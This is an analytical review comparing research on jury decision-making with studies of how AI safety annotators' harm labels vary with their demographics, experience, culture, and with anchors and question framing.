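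Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. They all watched the same video. Half believed that the protesters were demonstrating against abortion outside an abortion clinic. The other half believed that they were outside a military recruitment centre, demonstrating against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay people from the armed forces. Participants had to say what the protesters had done and whether it broke a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who wanted to enter the building.

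The researchers needed footage that could pass as a protest against either abortion or the military, which was hard to find because the two kinds of protesters tend to look very different. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, they filmed when members of the Westboro church, known for preaching against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large counter-demonstration. A test on judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe the footage showed either protest.

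Among people with hierarchical and communitarian views, 39% saw the protesters block pedestrians at the abortion clinic, and 74% saw them do so at the recruitment centre. Among people with egalitarian and individualist views, the figures were 76% at the clinic and 45% at the recruitment centre. For each of the other two combinations of views, the figures differed by about 20 points between the two locations. Participants disagreed similarly about whether protesters had screamed in people's faces.

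Each group was the stricter one in one version and the more lenient one in the other, so a fixed trait such as leniency or distrust of the police can't explain the result. The versions differed in whether the protesters' cause fitted the viewer's values. Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to "cultural cognition", an unconscious tendency to see facts in a way that suits one's group. They predicted the pattern before running the study, which makes their explanation more convincing than one devised after seeing which groups disagree.

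A contested subject doesn't always split people, though. In a later experiment, reported in *"Ideology" or "situation sense"?*, Kahan asked members of the public whether an officer had broken a statute by alerting a family-counselling centre. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation. The two groups' answers diverged only when the centre opposed abortion. Annotators from these two groups therefore won't necessarily disagree about an item just because it concerns abortion.

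### Harassment and sexual violence

The punitive damages researchers said that their findings might not extend to sexual harassment. Maria Rotundo and colleagues provided some evidence on this in their 2001 paper *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment*, which found that women regarded a broader range of behaviour as harassment than men did, with an average d of 0.30. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average woman would rate behaviour as more harassing than about 62% of men would, so men's and women's views overlap a great deal.

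The gap also depended on the behaviour. It was larger for derogatory attitudes towards women, pressure for dates and physical sexual contact than for sexual propositions or sexual coercion, such as threatening somebody's job to obtain sex. Women's experience of harassment is presumably at least as relevant to coercion as to pressure for dates. The gap is probably smaller for coercion because nearly everybody condemns it, whereas people agree less about when asking a colleague out becomes harassment. Experience therefore seems to divide people mostly where the norm is unclear.

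An older meta-analysis of sexual assault cases also found women more likely than men to convict. Jurors who all condemn rape can still disagree about the verdict, because they usually have to decide whether to believe the person who reports the assault.

Jurors of the same sex can also judge differently because of their experiences. *More Severe Juror Sexual Abuse Strengthens Empathy for Child Sexual Abuse Victims* (2025) builds on a 2020 finding that mock jurors who had suffered sexual abuse were more likely than others to believe child victims and to convict. Being a woman is a rough proxy for having suffered sexual abuse, since many women have not experienced it and some men have.

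The evidence for a gap between male and female jurors is fairly consistent in sexual cases, but for other crimes even the direction of the gap is in doubt. Meaux, Cox and Kopkin (2018), in *Sentencing, sex, and selective chivalry*, gave mock jurors an ambiguous assault case with no sexual motive. Women were more confident than men that the defendant was guilty, whatever the sex of the defendant or the victim. But *The Role of Defendant Gender and PTSD Diagnosis* states that women are often more lenient than men outside cases of sexual violence, which contradicts the small overall effect that Devine and Caughlin found.

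### Race on real juries

Mock jurors know that researchers are watching. Hunt suggests that White participants may avoid harsh judgments of Black defendants because they don't want to seem prejudiced, which could explain why Devine and Caughlin found no average effect. Real trials avoid this problem, but lawyers help choose the jury, so juries with different racial compositions may also have heard different kinds of cases.

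In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied felony trials in Florida from 2000 to 2010. They looked at the pool of people from which the court would pick a jury, because its racial composition varied from day to day more or less by chance, before lawyers had any say. When the pool was entirely White, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. When it included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

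This effect is far larger than those in most mock-jury experiments. It is also an effect on a whole group's verdict, so it is hard to compare with differences between individuals. A Black member of the pool might join the jury and vote differently, or change what the other jurors are willing to say. Even one who was not seated could change which other people the lawyers rejected. The study shows that the composition of the pool matters, but not that Black and White jurors read the same evidence differently.

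In *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition*, Lehmann and Smith used surveys to compare real jurors who had heard the same case, in Los Angeles, Maricopa County, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Before deliberation, Black jurors leaned more towards the defence than other jurors did, especially when the defendant was also Black. Jurors with higher incomes leaned most consistently towards the prosecution.

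Hunt describes a survey in four metropolitan areas in which Black jurors were less likely than White or Latino jurors to vote guilty on the first ballot when the defendant belonged to a minority. This difference came mostly from drug cases with Black defendants in Washington, D.C., and did not appear in the jurors' judgments after deliberation. Annotators give only something like a first ballot, without deliberating, so their labels would keep such a difference.

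### Experience and contested meaning

These results suggest that group membership predicts little about jurors' judgments when people agree on the facts and the norm, and more when a case relates to a group's experience or has a contested social meaning. For example, hardly anyone thinks a company may ignore a faulty safety cap, but many people disagree about when the police deserve trust, and some have had much worse encounters with them than others.

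This explanation could easily become circular, since "contested" may just mean that groups disagree. The protest experiment avoids this problem because the researchers specified in advance which people would see more blocking in which version. For most of the other results, researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the data.

It is also harder than it sounds to predict people's judgments from their experience. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter in the chase case, reasonably suggested that his colleagues would have found the video less alarming if they had learned to drive when most fast driving was on two-lane roads. But in the study by Kahan and colleagues, older participants did not see Harris's driving as less dangerous than younger ones did, though they were more likely to think that the chase was not worth the risk. Panel designers should therefore be wary of assuming,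 without evidence, which experiences will matter for which items.

Experience and politics also don't explain every gap. Women gave higher ratings than men even to product injuries, where neither offers an obvious reason for the difference. That difference could come partly from how people use a rating scale. Experience and politics better explain why groups disagree about which cases are worse than why one group generally gives higher or lower numbers.

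### Disagreement about facts and about severity

Participants in the punitive damages study could disagree only about how bad the conduct was, because the facts were not in dispute. The people who watched the chase had to decide for themselves how dangerous it was, and those who watched the protest had to decide whether anyone had blocked the door. The groups in the chase and protest studies may have had quite similar views on how wrong it is to endanger the public or block a door, but they disagreed about whether it had happened or who had caused it.

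Beliefs about the wider world can have the same effect. Forensic Magazine's *Study: False Beliefs about Prevalence of Crime Influence Juries* describes an experiment that asked people how often adults in positions of trust sexually abuse girls and how often girls make false allegations. Someone who thinks false allegations are common has a reason to doubt a witness, even if they consider child abuse as serious as anyone else does.

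An annotator can see the whole text of an answer but usually has to predict the harm that would follow from it. For example, the PKU-SafeRLHF handbook includes advice to organise a protest that the government may consider illegal. Annotators may disagree about whether the protest would be a peaceful march or a riot, and whether the police would keep order or beat people. If they then choose different severity levels, the labels will look like a clash of values, although the annotators might agree completely on how bad a riot is.

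Asking annotators separate questions about how likely an answer is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be would help show what they disagree about. Evidence can settle at least part of a disagreement about likelihood. For instance, an expert could tell annotators whether a recipe for a poison works. But evidence is unlikely to settle every disagreement, because the participants in the protest experiment all had the same evidence and still saw different things.

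A written rule may not solve the problem either. Like annotators following guidelines in prescriptive labelling, those participants were applying a law that named the forbidden conduct, not giving their personal opinion of the protest. Clear instructions still help, and Hunt notes that racial bias in mock death-penalty cases was stronger among jurors who didn't fully understand their instructions. But annotators whose guideline forbids "intimidation" must still decide whether a given text is intimidating, and their answers may depend on whose side the text is on.

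## How much do safety labels depend on who gives them?

Most projects have three to five annotators judge each item, which is too few to show whether social groups see harm differently. If two women call a chatbot's answer unsafe and one man calls it safe, the split may reflect a difference between women and men, or just between those three people. To find out, researchers need a large, mixed panel to judge the same items. Since 2023, several teams, many of them at Google, have built datasets of such judgments.

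### A hundred annotators on every conversation

Much of the later work uses a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 annotators in the United States judge the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. They dropped 19 annotators for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 labels per conversation. They also recruited 173 annotators in the United States and India to label another 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 labels.

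In the smaller set, annotators answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made that annotator's label for the conversation "unsafe". Even under this strict rule, just over 60% of the labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for annotators, also labelled the 350 conversations. The majority label from the lay annotators differed from the expert label on 34% of them. On 30% of all 350, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", so a company that relied on the lay majority would have passed those conversations against the advice of its own staff.

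Researchers can also use *DICES* to compare social groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 labels from 252 annotators. Neither race nor gender alone clearly predicted the labels, but combinations of the two did. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were less than half the odds for a White man. South Asian women, however, were less likely than White annotators to call a conversation safe. Treating Asian women as one group would have hidden both results.

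However, dividing annotators into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. In the model, the chance that an Indigenous annotator would say "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a much steeper rise than among White annotators, but only ten annotators were Indigenous. The paper also contradicts itself on age. According to its results, older annotators gave fewer "safe" labels, but according to its discussion, younger annotators gave more "unsafe" labels.

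### Images that divide people

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) studied harm ratings of AI-generated images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They asked about 630 annotators, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity, to rate how harmful about 1,000 images were, from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Black annotators averaged 1.20 and White annotators 0.77, with the other ethnic groups in between. The averages for the three generations were almost identical, at 0.96 or 0.97.

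The gender and race gaps are real but small. A randomly chosen woman has about a 55% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen man, and a Black annotator has about a 57% chance of giving a higher rating than a White annotator. If the ratings followed a bell curve, these probabilities would correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.18 and 0.25, close to the small effects in the meta-analyses of mock jurors.

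DIVE, the full dataset in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), has 637 annotators and about 32 ratings per image. The images come from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce something unsafe. Five annotators trained on a safety policy had already labelled each image, and the researchers favoured images on which opinions had split. Agreement in DIVE is therefore low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and would presumably be higher for a random sample of images.

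Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see how differences between groups would affect an ordinary dataset. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked whether only one average was above the line for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two panels disagreed at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of the other annotators passed, so about one in 18 would change label with the ethnicity of the panel. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

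Broad groups can also hide narrower ones whose members agree more with each other. The researchers divided the agreement inside each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black annotators overall, but 1.39 for those in Generation Z, 1.30 for millennials and only 1.06 for Generation X. Agreement in DIVE is so low overall that even in a group with a ratio of 1.39, members still often disagree.

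Policy-trained annotators were stricter than the public in DICES, but in the 2024 analysis they were more lenient than the mixed panel. Most of the trained annotators rated a quarter of the images safe that the panel rated unsafe, and the gap was widest for bias. So experts aren't always stricter than the public. Their labels depend on the policy they apply, and a policy may cover dangerous advice better than insulting stereotypes. But the researchers didn't know the trained annotators' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who was applying it.

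### Harmful to me or harmful to others

The DIVE annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ratings. Its averages are slightly lower than those published in 2024, but the pattern is the same.

| Annotators | How harmful do you find this? | How harmful would others find this? |
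|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also differed less in their predictions about others than in their own ratings. The gap between Black and White annotators fell from 0.39 to 0.19, and the gap between women and men from 0.21 to 0.08. Individual annotators also agreed more in their predictions about others, with an agreement score of 0.66 against 0.57, although the paper's text states the reverse.

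Wang and colleagues call the second question "harm to others", but it asks annotators to guess other people's opinions rather than judge whether an image would hurt anyone. A developer who asked only this question would get more consistent labels, partly because annotators imagine public opinion in much the same way. About half of the difference between Black and White annotators would disappear from the data, even though their own views hadn't changed.

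The researchers suspected that women and non-White annotators gave higher ratings because more of the images showed people like them. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and compared women and men again, then removed 200 images about race or nationality and compared White and non-White annotators. The differences hardly changed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that experience causes the gaps. Experience could still play a part, because someone who has faced prejudice may also be quicker to notice it against others.

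Some annotators disagreed about what they were looking at. Given a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man, an image generator produced a man covered in something red. Twenty-eight annotators marked the image as violent and four marked it as not harmful. Some took the red for blood, while others pointed out that the prompt said paint. Like the viewers of the police chase, they could have had the same views on violence and still given different labels.

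### How much of the variation comes from the annotator

A gap between averages doesn't show how much the annotator matters compared with the item. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures both. In the study, 100 annotators in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, requests that a user might send to a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children. A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and an algorithm selected 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range. One selected prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

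Li and colleagues also collected each annotator's demographic details and answers to questionnaires on values, morality and empathy. They then fitted models to predict the ratings and measured the share of the variation that each model explained:

R² = variance of the predicted ratings / variance of the actual ratings

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every prompt the overall average rating, and an R² of 1 means they account for every difference between ratings.

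Annotators' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation. The figure rose to 6.9% when the model allowed the effect of one trait to depend on another. For instance, political differences were larger among people who had experienced abuse online. Features of the prompts, such as whether a request involved crime or danger to a child, explained 27.3%.

Annotators who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings. Those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, though race, sexual orientation and politics slightly changed how much weight annotators gave to harm to children.

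The effect of an annotator's trait can also change direction from one item to another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a case in which a chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, apparently as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. The researchers don't claim that education caused the difference. A single coefficient for education would hide it by averaging across items.

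The study's design limits how much annotators' traits alone can explain, so the gap between 2.3% and 27.3% doesn't prove that the annotator hardly matters. A trait such as education has one value per person, so on its own it can explain why one annotator gives higher ratings than another overall, but not why the same annotator gives one prompt a 10 and another a 90. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so most of the variation is between prompts, which traits alone can't explain. If differences between annotators' average ratings made up 20% of the total variation, for example, traits could explain at most 20%, and 2.3% would be more than a tenth of that maximum. Traits would explain a larger share if the same people rated 150 similarly harmful prompts.

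Part of the 6.9% may reflect chance patterns in this panel, because the model with interactions used 24 terms to describe only 100 people. The 27.3% is the share of variation explained by the prompt features that the researchers measured, not by everything about a prompt that affects its rating. The remaining variation includes annotators' inconsistency from one moment to the next and personal differences that no questionnaire captured.

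### Why a small share can change a label

An annotator trait that explains little of the variation in ratings can still decide the labels of borderline items. Suppose a trait splits annotators into two equal groups and explains 2.3% of the variation in ratings of one item. The groups' average ratings are then about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the line between safe and unsafe falls halfway between those averages, about 56% of one group and 44% of the other will call the item unsafe.

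A panel of five from the stricter group would then reach a majority for "unsafe" about 61% of the time, compared with 39% for a panel from the other group. With panels of 101, the figures would be about 89% and 11%. A larger panel averages out individual quirks but not the difference between the groups, so recruiting more annotators from the same group makes the label depend more on which group they come from.

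The same gap makes no difference for an item far from the line. If both groups' averages are around two standard deviations above the line, at least 96% of each group will call the item unsafe. This fits the DIVE simulations, in which most images got the same label from both panels.

### Annotators in different countries

All the annotators in PluriHarms lived in the United States, and most research on social groups is similarly limited. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both their annotators' demographics and where the annotators came from. They found eight, including DIVE and the part of DICES with annotators in India.

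The researchers placed each annotator's country on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (a priority on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Countries with similar values and history form a cultural zone. In six of the eight datasets, an annotator's zone helped to predict their labels even when the model already included their demographics. On average, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by about 5%. That variation covers only differences between people's overall levels, not all the variation in ratings, so the figure isn't comparable with the 2.3% in PluriHarms.

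One dataset, with a reduction of over 18%, also raises the average considerably. Annotators from each culture judged their own set of images in that dataset, so the effects of culture and content are hard to separate. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because its annotators lived in the United States and Britain and their ethnicity already captured much of their background.

Saakyan and colleagues next divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that annotators from only one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In one, a social media user calls the Catholic Church disgusting and asks how long it will take to wise up. None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expressive countries found the post harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets the researchers could test, about 10% of items were of this kind. A panel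 with no annotators from the relevant quadrant would have passed these items as safe.

That 10% is a rough estimate. The method accepts a quadrant with only three annotators, and two "unsafe" votes out of three can be enough if the other quadrants clearly consider the item safe. Under a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%. The method also counts any rating above zero on a graded scale as unsafe. Leaving aside one dataset on hate speech, in the three datasets with the most such items, the majority came from the quadrant with traditional, survival-oriented values. People in that quadrant may object to different things, or they may give higher ratings to everything.

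*DIASAFETY-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, shows how large a difference between countries can look when the panel is small. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short chatbot dialogues. The new dataset has 959 unsafe dialogues, compared with 501 in the original. But a tie among the six volunteers counted as unsafe, and automatic classifiers had produced many of the original labels. Six people also can't represent Nigeria and India. The result justifies a larger study, but it is weak evidence of what Nigerians think is unsafe.

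### From a group to one of its members

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In DIVE, women gave higher ratings than men on average, but in a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman's rating would be higher only about 55% of the time. A single woman on a panel therefore represents "the female view" poorly, and a man may well share that view.

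Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict individual labels. They trained a model on toxicity labels that 5,002 annotators had given to social media comments, with a separate component for each annotator. They then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The predictions did not improve significantly. The researchers also assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes, which worked about as well as the real ones. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

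However, the model had already learned from about 20 labels by each person. The experiment shows that knowing a person's group adds little once a developer knows how that person labels, but not whether it helps predict the labels of someone whose labels the developer hasn't seen.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offered an explanation for the mixed results in this field. They described each label as a sum of three parts:

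label = baseline for the text + shift for the annotator's background + individual remainder

Knowing an annotator's background can help predict the shift in their label associated with that background, but not the remainder, which is usually much larger. If n people judge a text and the remainder has variance σ², averaging their labels reduces that variance to σ²/n. Averaging doesn't shrink the shift in this way, so the shift is easier to see in an average than in one person's label.

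The team tested this on DICES and two other datasets by having language models predict whether each annotator would find a text offensive. Information about the annotator's background barely improved predictions for individuals, raising balanced accuracy (50% is chance) from 58.7% to at most 58.9%. But it raised the correlation between each text's average prediction and its average real label from 0.43 to 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the method.

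Part of this gain may come simply from varying the input. A model that sees only the text will probably give much the same answer for every annotator, so it will tend to predict that everyone or no one objects. Adding annotator profiles varies its answers, and their average can then fall in between even if the model has learned little about the groups.

In the raw labels, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who judged the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Annotators' backgrounds therefore only weakly predict their individual judgments, though background information is still useful for checking whether a panel resembles the public.

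### Annotators beside jurors

The clearest match with the jury evidence is in how women and men differ. In the punitive damages study, women rated the companies more severely but ranked the cases almost exactly as men did. In DIVE, women also flagged most of the images that men flagged, as they would if both groups ranked the images alike but women rated them as more harmful. Women's average rating was higher by about 6% of the scale in both studies, a difference of 0.37 on the 0-to-6 punishment scale and 0.23 on the 0-to-4 harm scale.

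Results on race appear to conflict more, possibly because the studies covered different kinds of harm. Black and White Texans ranked product injuries almost identically, while panels of different ethnicities disagreed about dozens of DIVE images. That disagreement was largest for bias, which fits Sunstein and colleagues' expectation that race would matter more for civil rights violations than for faulty products.

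The evidence on experience is harder to reconcile. Jurors who had suffered sexual abuse were more likely to believe child victims, and PluriHarms annotators who had encountered more abuse online saw more harm. Yet women's and non-White annotators' answers in DIVE still differed from other annotators' after researchers removed the images most closely related to their identity. An image's connection to an annotator's identity may be a poor measure of relevant experience.

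None of these annotation studies reports the correlation between two groups' average ratings across all the items, which is the comparison that made the Texas results so striking. DIVE has the data for it, but a fair test would need to allow for group size. Each image has about 16 ratings from women and 16 from men. If the agreement of 0.24 is treated as the correlation between two individuals, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.83 between two random groups of 16. A correlation of 0.83 between women and men would therefore mean that their rankings of the images differ no more than those of two random groups, even though 0.83 is well below the 0.974 in Texas.

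Sunstein and colleagues guessed that groups who disagree about how serious a kind of wrong is still rank the cases within it similarly. The same calculation within the bias category would test this. No study appears to have asked the same people to judge both a jury case and a chatbot's answers, so a difference between the jury and chatbot literatures could come from the task, the subject or the people who took part.

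## How far do wording, order and suggested numbers move a judgment of harm?

The same annotator may judge the same item differently after seeing a suggested number (an anchor), a differently worded question or a much worse item. A change in judgment caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. Jury researchers have studied anchors the most, because lawyers routinely ask juries to award a specific amount of money.

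### Sums that lawyers suggest

In 1996, the psychologists Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested how much a plaintiff's demand affects the award. According to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), larger demands led mock jurors to award more but did not make them think the plaintiff had suffered more. A large demand might be fair evidence that an injury is serious, but if jurors had awarded more for that reason, their view of the injury should have changed too.

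Some researchers expected an absurdly high demand to backfire by making the plaintiff less credible. The evidence for this "boomerang" effect is mixed, and Chapman and Bornstein found that even extreme demands raised awards.

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of anchors in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group that saw no anchor, the average effect was d = 0.58. If answers follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who saw a high anchor would give a higher number than the average person who saw none. In studies without a control group, d was 0.91, presumably because they compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two pull answers in opposite directions. The pooled results showed signs of publication bias, where studies that find no effect go unpublished, so the true averages are probably somewhat smaller.

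*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis of anchoring in general, supports the legal result. Across 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, the average effect was 0.825 (Hedges' g, nearly the same as d), compared with the legal figure of 0.91. The average remained large after corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people came across it only incidentally, or when they had an incentive to be accurate.

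The legal studies give more cause for concern about random numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues describe experiments by Birte Englich and others in which participants, including professional judges, chose prison terms. The terms they chose moved towards the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it had been picked at random. The demand may have seemed relevant because it came from a prosecutor, even though they knew it wasn't.

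A number can influence a judgment even when it isn't a recommendation. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* reviews an experiment in which judges read about a serious injury and awarded an average of $1,249,000. Other judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for falling below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded an average of $882,000, or 29% less.

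*What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* found a correlation of 0.84 between the sums claimants sought and the sums courts awarded in fatal negligence cases. This is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it, because people with stronger cases may ask for more.

These effects are large compared with the differences between social groups. The gender and race gaps in ratings of AI-generated images were only about d = 0.18 and d = 0.25, respectively. The comparison is rough, because most legal anchors concern money or prison terms, and a suggested number can't shift an answer as far on a bounded scale.

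### A changed belief or a changed scale

Psychologists disagree about how an anchor affects judgment. Under the selective accessibility model, people first consider whether the anchor could be the right answer and call to mind whatever supports it. Even if they reject it, those facts are still fresh when they look for another answer. A juror who hears a demand for $5 million might think of years of pain and sleepless nights, and come to believe the injury is worse than they otherwise would have.

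According to scale distortion theory, the demand makes a sum such as $500,000 seem smaller, so a juror whose view of the injury hasn't changed awards more. Chapman and Bornstein's result fits this theory better, because awards rose while perceived severity did not. The result isn't decisive, since the demand could have changed other beliefs, such as what sum is normal for such a case. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support either theory over the other, and suggest that each may explain some kinds of anchoring.

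The difference matters to anyone who has to repair a set of anchored labels. Here is a simple way to write the pull of an anchor:

answer = (1 − w) × s + w × a

Anchoring can be modeled by writing an annotator's answer as (1 − w)s + wa, where s is the rating the annotator would have given without an anchor, a is the anchor, and w is the strength of the pull. Suppose w is 0.3, and an annotator would have rated item X at 4 and item Y at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. If the instructions show an example rated 6, the answers become 4.6 and 3.9. X still ranks above Y, so a developer who uses only the order is unaffected. But if everything above 3.5 counts as unsafe, Y has changed from safe to unsafe.

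An anchor does more damage when it differs from item to item. If an AI model suggests 1 for X and 6 for Y, the answers become 3.1 and 3.9, which reverses the order of X and Y.

If the suggested numbers changed only how annotators used the scale, a developer who recorded the suggestions could estimate w from a control group and solve for s. The same annotators' pairwise choices would probably still be sound, because they involve no numbers. If the suggestions changed what annotators believe, their pairwise choices may have shifted too, and a single w would not fit because the pull would depend on what each item brought to mind. The safest fix would then be to collect new labels from people who never saw the suggestions.

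To get some idea of whether a suggested number changed people's judgment of harm or only how they use the rating scale, a developer can copy Chapman and Bornstein and ask a second question that people can answer without a number, such as which of two answers is more harmful. If the suggested number moves the ratings but not the choices, it has probably changed only how people use the scale.

### "Large" or "small" first, then a number

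The legal scholar Valerie Hans and the psychologist Valerie Reyna think that jurors reach a damages award through its rough meaning, or gist. In their model, set out in *From Meaning to Money* (Hans, Helm and Reyna, 2018), a juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves any damages, and then whether they should be low or high. "Medium" is a vaguer category for cases that seem to be neither. The juror then looks for a number that feels low, medium or high. Some numbers have such a meaning in everyday life (a dollar is little, a million is a lot), and others come from the case, such as medical bills or the lawyer's demand.

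If this is right, a number should have more influence when it helps people judge what counts as a lot. In a 2015 experiment, Reyna, Hans and others had mock jurors set an award for pain and suffering after a car accident. The jury foreman mentioned a sum and described it as either the national median annual income or the cost of renovating a courtroom. Awards varied less among jurors given the income figure than among those given the renovation figure or no figure. The foreman's remark that the sum was large or small made a difference only when the figure was the renovation cost.

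Hans and colleagues later tested small and large anchors on 154 people. A large income figure raised awards and a small one lowered them, but large and small renovation costs made no significant difference. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Awards that participants regarded as "medium" varied most, as the theory predicts.

*Time is Money*, an experiment with 732 people, also suggests that the form of a number matters. Large lump-sum demands raised awards, but demands of similar size expressed as an amount per unit of time did not, possibly because a daily rate gives jurors less sense of what a large total would be. The daily rates did affect whether people found the defendant liable, though.

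On this account, an annotator first thinks "quite bad" and then looks for the matching number, which is a good reason to describe every level of a severity scale. The account may also help explain why the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators rated so many unsafe answers "moderate", since some of those ratings could be hedges.

### The wording and timing of the question

A jury that awards money for pain could be answering either of two questions. *Framing the Jury* (McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer, 1995) distinguishes a "making whole" question, how much money would restore the victim after the injury, from a "selling price" question, how much the victim would have wanted beforehand to accept it. The pain is the same in both, but people often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the selling price should be higher. Professional training doesn't remove this kind of effect.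 In eight studies with over a thousand judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Framing and the Judiciary*, found that judges evaluated cases differently depending on whether the facts appeared as gains or losses.

Safety questions can differ in a similar way. "Would you remove this answer?" and "Would you allow this answer?" describe the same decision, but the first implies that the answer is already published and the second that it is awaiting permission.

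The number of boxes on a form can also affect judgments of harm. In an experiment reported in *Measuring damages for lost enjoyment of life*, some mock jurors received instructions that defined lost enjoyment of life as a separate loss from pain and suffering. Their awards were larger only if they also had to enter a separate sum for it. Safety forms often list many harms. In DICES, for example, a "yes" to any of 16 questions made a conversation count as unsafe. If an annotator had an independent 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, 28% of harmless conversations would be marked unsafe. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but a longer checklist gives people more chances to find harm.

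The timing of instructions can also affect awards. Greene and Bornstein (2000), in *Precious Little Guidance*, describe a mock trial over toxic chemicals with several plaintiffs. Jurors who heard the instructions on compensation before the evidence gave the most to the worst-injured plaintiff and the least to the least injured, while those who heard them afterwards did not distinguish between the plaintiffs. However, in a trial in which the evidence favoured the plaintiffs, early instructions led to higher awards, perhaps because the instructions had led jurors to look for evidence of damage.

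Greene and Bornstein also compare two tests of whether mock jurors had understood their instructions on damages. In one, participants answered about 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly. In the other, they had to recall the legal definitions themselves, and the median score was 5%. The two tests used different instructions, but recalling a rule is also harder than recognising it. Annotators should therefore read the guideline before the item and still be able to see it when they answer.

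### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Many annotators now start with a label that an AI model has suggested, as the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators did. Such a label seems likely to strongly anchor their judgment because it is relevant, comes from an apparently competent source, and is already in the form of an answer.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied how a language model's suggestions affect annotators in tasks with more than one plausible answer. They collected over 7,000 labels from 410 annotators, some of whom saw the suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Annotators adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models then appeared to perform better when the researchers evaluated them against these labels, as one would expect when a model's suggestions have influenced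 the labels.

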